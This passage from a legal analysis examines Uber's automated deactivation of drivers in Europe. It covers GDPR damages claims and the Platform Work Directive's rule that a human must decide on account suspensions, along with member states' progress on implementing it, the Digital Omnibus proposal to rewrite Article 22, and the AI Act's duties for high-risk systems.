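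Low ratings raise the same problem. If company policy was to remove every driver below a certain average, Uber can argue that an employee would have removed the driver too. The driver would answer that a meaningful review includes the power to make an exception, for example if several bad ratings came from one week when the car's heating was broken. Neither side can easily prove what a reviewer would have done, so the court might have to estimate the chance that the driver would have kept the account.

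The amount of compensation should be easier to prove. Bank statements and trip records from before the deactivation would show what a driver usually earned. The court would subtract costs the driver saved and income from other apps during the same hours. Drivers may need Uber's data for this calculation, so the access to their files that they have long fought for would be useful here.

Most people who have won damages under the GDPR in the Netherlands did not have losses of this kind. CMS reports a handful of awards between €250 and €500, and one of €2,500. A driver who proves several months of lost income could receive much more, but one who was blocked for an hour might recover too little to be worth the paperwork, which is the main reason for a collective claim. Drivers would find it even harder to win compensation only for Uber's failure to inform them, because they would have to show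 what damage the missing information caused.

### Suing while the fine is under challenge

Drivers can claim compensation before the dispute over the fine ends. The CJEU held in 2023 that people can use the administrative and civil routes under the GDPR independently and at the same time. A civil court could still pause a damages claim to avoid contradicting the administrative judges, and Uber would probably ask it to.

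Waiting would have advantages for the drivers. A final judgment against Uber would be powerful evidence of the violation, although the GDPR, unlike competition law, does not make an authority's final decision binding in claims for damages. The published decision may also show which deactivations the AP examined and why it concluded that no human took part. The drivers would still have to prove their own losses.

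Waiting is also risky, because under Dutch law a claim for damages generally expires five years after the person knew of the damage and who was responsible for it. A driver who lost an account in 2019 could already be too late unless he or a representative had formally reserved the claim in writing. He could argue that he didn't know enough to sue until the AP found that software alone had made the decision. Uber would reply that he knew at once that it had blocked him and he had lost his income, and that by 2020 British drivers were already arguing in court that software was to blame.

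If Uber's challenge succeeds, its effect on drivers' compensation claims depends on the reason. If a court only lowers the fine, the finding that Uber broke the law remains and the drivers' claims are unaffected. If it concludes that employees really did decide on permanent deactivations, drivers who lost their accounts over low ratings will find it much harder to win, but those whom the software blocked temporarily could still pursue their claims. If it annuls the fine because the AP acted too late, that would not show that Uber had treated any drivers lawfully.

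## New European rules on automated management of workers

The drivers whom Uber deactivated between 2018 and 2022 have to rely on the law of that time. People who work through an app today may have more protection, because the EU has since passed two laws that cover software used to manage workers. The law that matters most to drivers is the Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and most missed the deadline. The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22.

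### A human must decide

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). To help them prove that they are employees, the Directive presumes employment when the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work. Its main rules on software also protect self-employed people, so a driver does not have to win an employment case first.

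Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This rule is much stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions. It also applies to restrictions of any length. The Directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limitation on a person's ability to work through it, so Uber's argument that its temporary deactivations were usually brief would not help it under this rule.

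Karim, the hypothetical driver whose app stopped at 19:02 on a Friday, would have a simple case under this rule, because an employee would have had to decide on the block before it took effect. Restoring his access on Monday would not make the block lawful, even if the company could show that it had to act at once.

The Directive requires a human to make the initial decision and also gives people a right to human review afterwards. Some summaries make the rule sound weaker by referring to human review, which can come after software has already blocked the driver. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) mentions "access to human review of significant decisions", and Global Workplace Insider's *The Platform Work Act implementing the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) states that account suspensions must be "subject to human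 review".

The text is less clear about how carefully the human has to decide. Staff who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Article 10(5) sets no such standard for the person who decides on an account. A platform could therefore argue that an employee who approves a whole list of suspensions with one click has done enough. A court would probably reject this argument because the rule would then protect hardly anyone, but lawmakers could have ruled it out explicitly.

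Algorithms seem to deactivate many workers wrongly. Simet and Bacciarelli report on a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. This gives some support to having a person review each case before a worker is deactivated, though the survey can't show how often Uber made mistakes in Europe.

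### Information, reasons and review

The Directive's duties to inform cover systems that "take or support" decisions. A platform therefore owes an explanation even if an employee made the final decision. Under this rule, Uber's interview with the third driver in the Amsterdam deactivation case would not have defeated the claim to an explanation.

Under Articles 9 and 11, a platform has to provide:

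- by the first working day, written information on the kinds of decisions its software takes or supports, the main factors and their relative importance, and the grounds for blocking an account;
- by the day a block takes effect, the reasons for it in writing;
- access to a trained contact person who can discuss the facts and the reasons;
- within two weeks of a request for review, a precise written reply.

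For low ratings, the information should presumably include the minimum average and how the platform calculates it. The rule is less clear for fraud, because the Directive requires the "main parameters" but does not specify how much detail a platform may withhold to avoid helping people cheat.

If a decision infringed a person's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. Read literally, Article 11(3) sets a deadline for the correction that can pass before the platform has to reply to a request for review. Suppose a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but it would have to correct the suspension by 15 March, two weeks after the original decision.

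The platform also does not have to restore the account during the review, so an innocent driver could lose several weeks' income. The driver could claim it back under a separate right to compensation, but only afterwards, as under the GDPR.

Some self-employed people have no right to reasons and review under Article 11, because it excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own safeguards, including reasons for a suspension and normally 30 days' notice before the platform ends its service to them. It is doubtful whether Uber drivers are business users, because the 2019 regulation covers only platforms that qualify as "information society services", and in 2017 the CJEU held that Uber's service with non-professional drivers was a transport service instead. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion, so a human must still make the decision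 even for business users.

Under other articles, the platform must evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part, and must change or stop using a system if necessary to prevent further violations. It may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data on them while they are not working or offering to work. It may check a driver's selfie against his own earlier photo, but not identify him by searching a database of other people's faces. Drivers can also take their ratings to another platform, which would help those with a long record of good reviews more than those Uber has just removed for bad ones.

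Data protection authorities enforce these rules, and the maximum fine is the same as for Article 22.

### Which countries met the deadline

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the Directive's deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reports in more detail in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, omitting Lithuania.

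Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had called on the government to present one before the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protection. The Directive forbids using it as a reason to lower standards.

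The Netherlands is especially important because Uber has its European headquarters there. The government published a draft law, the *Wet platformwerk*, on 29 June 2026 and took comments until 24 August. By July it had acknowledged that it would miss the deadline, according to the law firm Houthoff's summary, *Draft legislation open for public consultation* (2026). The draft closely follows the Directive. It would allow only a human to restrict, suspend or end an account, and would let the AP impose fines up to the GDPR maximum.

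The draft's rules on software apply to platforms whose main EU establishment is in the Netherlands, the same test that made the AP the lead authority in the Uber case. They therefore seem to cover how Uber treats drivers in Paris as well as in Amsterdam. A driver in Amsterdam who works for Bolt, which is based in Estonia, might have to rely on Estonian law for these rights. The test makes sense for companies that run one system across Europe, but a French driver may have to wait for the Dutch parliament to act.

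**France** was still drafting its law at the start of December, and its labour minister had said the law would be late, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A collective agreement already gives French drivers some protection. In September 2023, ride-hailing platforms and drivers' representatives agreed on rules for transparency and for suspending or ending a driver's access to an app. The Directive lets countries add such agreements to its minimum rights, but France must still guarantee those rights.

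The delays matter because a directive generally binds a private company only through national law. Until that law exists, a driver can't sue Uber for breaking Article 10(5), and the AP can't fine it for doing so. Courts should interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, which might help a driver whose contract or labour law already requires fair treatment. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR applies directly in every member state because the GDPR is a regulation.

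On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times. The Commission can take late countries to the CJEU, which may fine them. In 2025, more than three years after the deadline for the EU's whistleblower directive, the CJEU ordered Germany to pay €34 million for passing its law late. At that pace, the first fines for missing this deadline would come in 2030.

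### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One change would rewrite the opening of Article 22.

| | Article 22 today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A company may take such decisions, but only in the three cases below |
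| Contract | Allowed if necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person | The same, regardless of whether a human could have taken the decision |
| Law | Allowed if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards | The same |
| Consent | Allowed with the person's explicit consent | The same |

The safeguards that follow, such as the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, would remain.

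Changing Article 22 from a right into a permission would probably have little legal effect, although it looks like a large change. The CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with three exceptions, and a permission limited to the same three cases would still prohibit everything else.

The new wording on contracts matters much more. Today, a company that automates a decision has to explain why a less intrusive method, such as having an employee decide, would not work. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could have made the decision would no longer count against the company. The decision would still have to be necessary for the contract. If several automated methods worked equally well, the proposal's preamble would require the company to use the least intrusive one.

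Industry supporters welcome this as a clarification. A bank could in theory have an employee read every application for a small online loan, so on a strict reading it could never show that automation was necessary. The exception would then have almost no use, which can hardly have been the intention. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) repeats the proposal's stated aim of simplifying the GDPR "whilst preserving the same level of data protection".

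EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate analysis, EDRi (2026) argues that the new test for contracts would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The second objection is better because the proposal treats a person applying for a small loan the same as someone whose livelihood depends on an existing contract. The loan applicant may prefer an instant answer and can apply elsewhere if the bank refuses. The person with the existing contract has much more to lose from a wrong decision.

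Governments seem to have been unconvinced by the proposed rewrite of Article 22. The Council's presidency, which chairs the negotiations between member states, circulated a revised draft on 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's draft appears to drop the rewrite. But a presidency draft is only a basis for negotiation, and Parliament also has to agree to the final law. It is unclear how far either institution had moved by December 2026. The present Article 22 applies until both adopt a new one.

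The package would also repeal the 2019 regulation that defines business users. Lawmakers would then have to preserve that definition or amend the Platform Work Directive, because otherwise it would be unclear whom Article 11 excludes.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding whether to end a work contract, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. According to the preamble, this also applies to people who provide services through platforms.

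The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. An employer using the system must assign trained staff to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before introducing it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask what role the system played in it. A company like Uber that builds its own software would have both sets of duties. Fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

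None of these duties requires a human to make each decision. Under the AI Act alone, a well-documented system with competent supervisors could still suspend a driver automatically. The logs might be the most useful part for drivers, because they could help show whether anyone looked at a file before the software blocked the account. Uber and the AP disagree on this point. But six months is a short time to keep the logs, given that the French drivers waited six years for a decision.

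The employment duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in a second omnibus, on AI, which moved faster than the one on the GDPR. The Council and Parliament had both adopted positions by the end of March 2026, according to a timeline on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, and both supported 2 December 2027 as the new date. IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* gave 1 August 2026, one day before the original deadline, as the expected date for the change to take effect. The duties therefore most likely apply from 2 December 2027, but if the change came late, they would already have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until the company significantly changes their design.

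Much of the software in the Uber case may not count as AI. An AI system has to infer from its input how to produce a result, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Software that compares a driver's average rating with a minimum almost certainly falls outside the definition, however serious the consequences. The fraud software would also fall outside it if Uber's staff had written all the rules, but would probably meet the definition if some rules used a risk score from a machine learning model.

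This is an odd result for drivers, who lose the same income either way. It could encourage a platform to keep a crude rule instead of adopting a more accurate model that brings extra duties. The AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as biased training data, so leaving simple rules to other laws makes some sense. But that makes the Directive, which covers both kinds of software, much more important for platform workers.

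### Uber's practices under each set of rules

The table assumes that Uber used the same software today, with no human assessment beforehand.

| Rules | Temporary deactivation for suspected fraud | Temporary or permanent deactivation for low ratings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | Prohibited unless an exception applies; Uber could argue that a brief block has no significant effect | Prohibited unless an exception applies, and the contract exception is very weak | In force |
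| Article 22 as proposed | Easier to justify as necessary for the contract | Slightly easier to justify, but Uber would still have to show that removing the driver was necessary | Proposal only |
| Platform Work Directive | Prohibited, however brief | Prohibited | Depends on national law |
| AI Act | Allowed, with high-risk duties if the software counts as AI | Allowed, and probably outside the Act | Employment duties probably apply from December 2027 |

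The proposed Article 22 could let software block a driver for fraud, but the Directive requires a human to make that decision. If both applied, the Directive should prevail, because its preamble describes the human decision as a requirement "in addition to" the GDPR. A platform could then meet the contract exception and still break the law by letting software block the driver. But if the EU loosened Article 22 before a country had implemented the Directive, drivers there would have less protection than they do now until the country implemented it.

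The Directive's most difficult gap is its lack of an emergency exception. Suppose a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver has threatened her with a knife. Most people would want the platform to stop sending him passengers immediately. Under Article 10(5), software may not do this even for the few minutes it takes an employee to read the report. A large company can keep staff on duty all night, and an employee who sees such a report first could suspend the driver within a minute or two, but this would be more expensive for a small platform. The Dutch draft contains no emergency exception, and member states probably can't add one, because they may depart from the Directive only in ways that favour workers.

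A human decision adds less when there is nothing to judge. A driver whose licence has expired may not legally carry passengers, yet the text still requires a person to block his account. A quick check has some value because the software could have the wrong date, but these are also the cases that staff are most likely to approve in long lists without reading them.

The Directive doesn't specify when a failed identity check becomes a suspension. Its preamble encourages platforms to verify reliably who is working, partly to stop people from renting out their accounts. If the app doesn't recognise a driver's face and won't let him start work, this may only be a request to prove his identity again. If he fails repeatedly and can't work for the rest of the day, it looks much more like a suspension.

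A platform could also leave a driver's account open but send him hardly any trips. The Directive's definition of a restriction includes limits on access to work, and Article 10(5) covers decisions that do equivalent harm. But software decides which driver gets each trip thousands of times a day, and a human can't approve each one. If low ratings gradually reduced a driver's share of trips until he could no longer earn a living, he would have a strong argument that a person should have made that decision. He would have to notice the pattern, and would need the platform's data to prove it.
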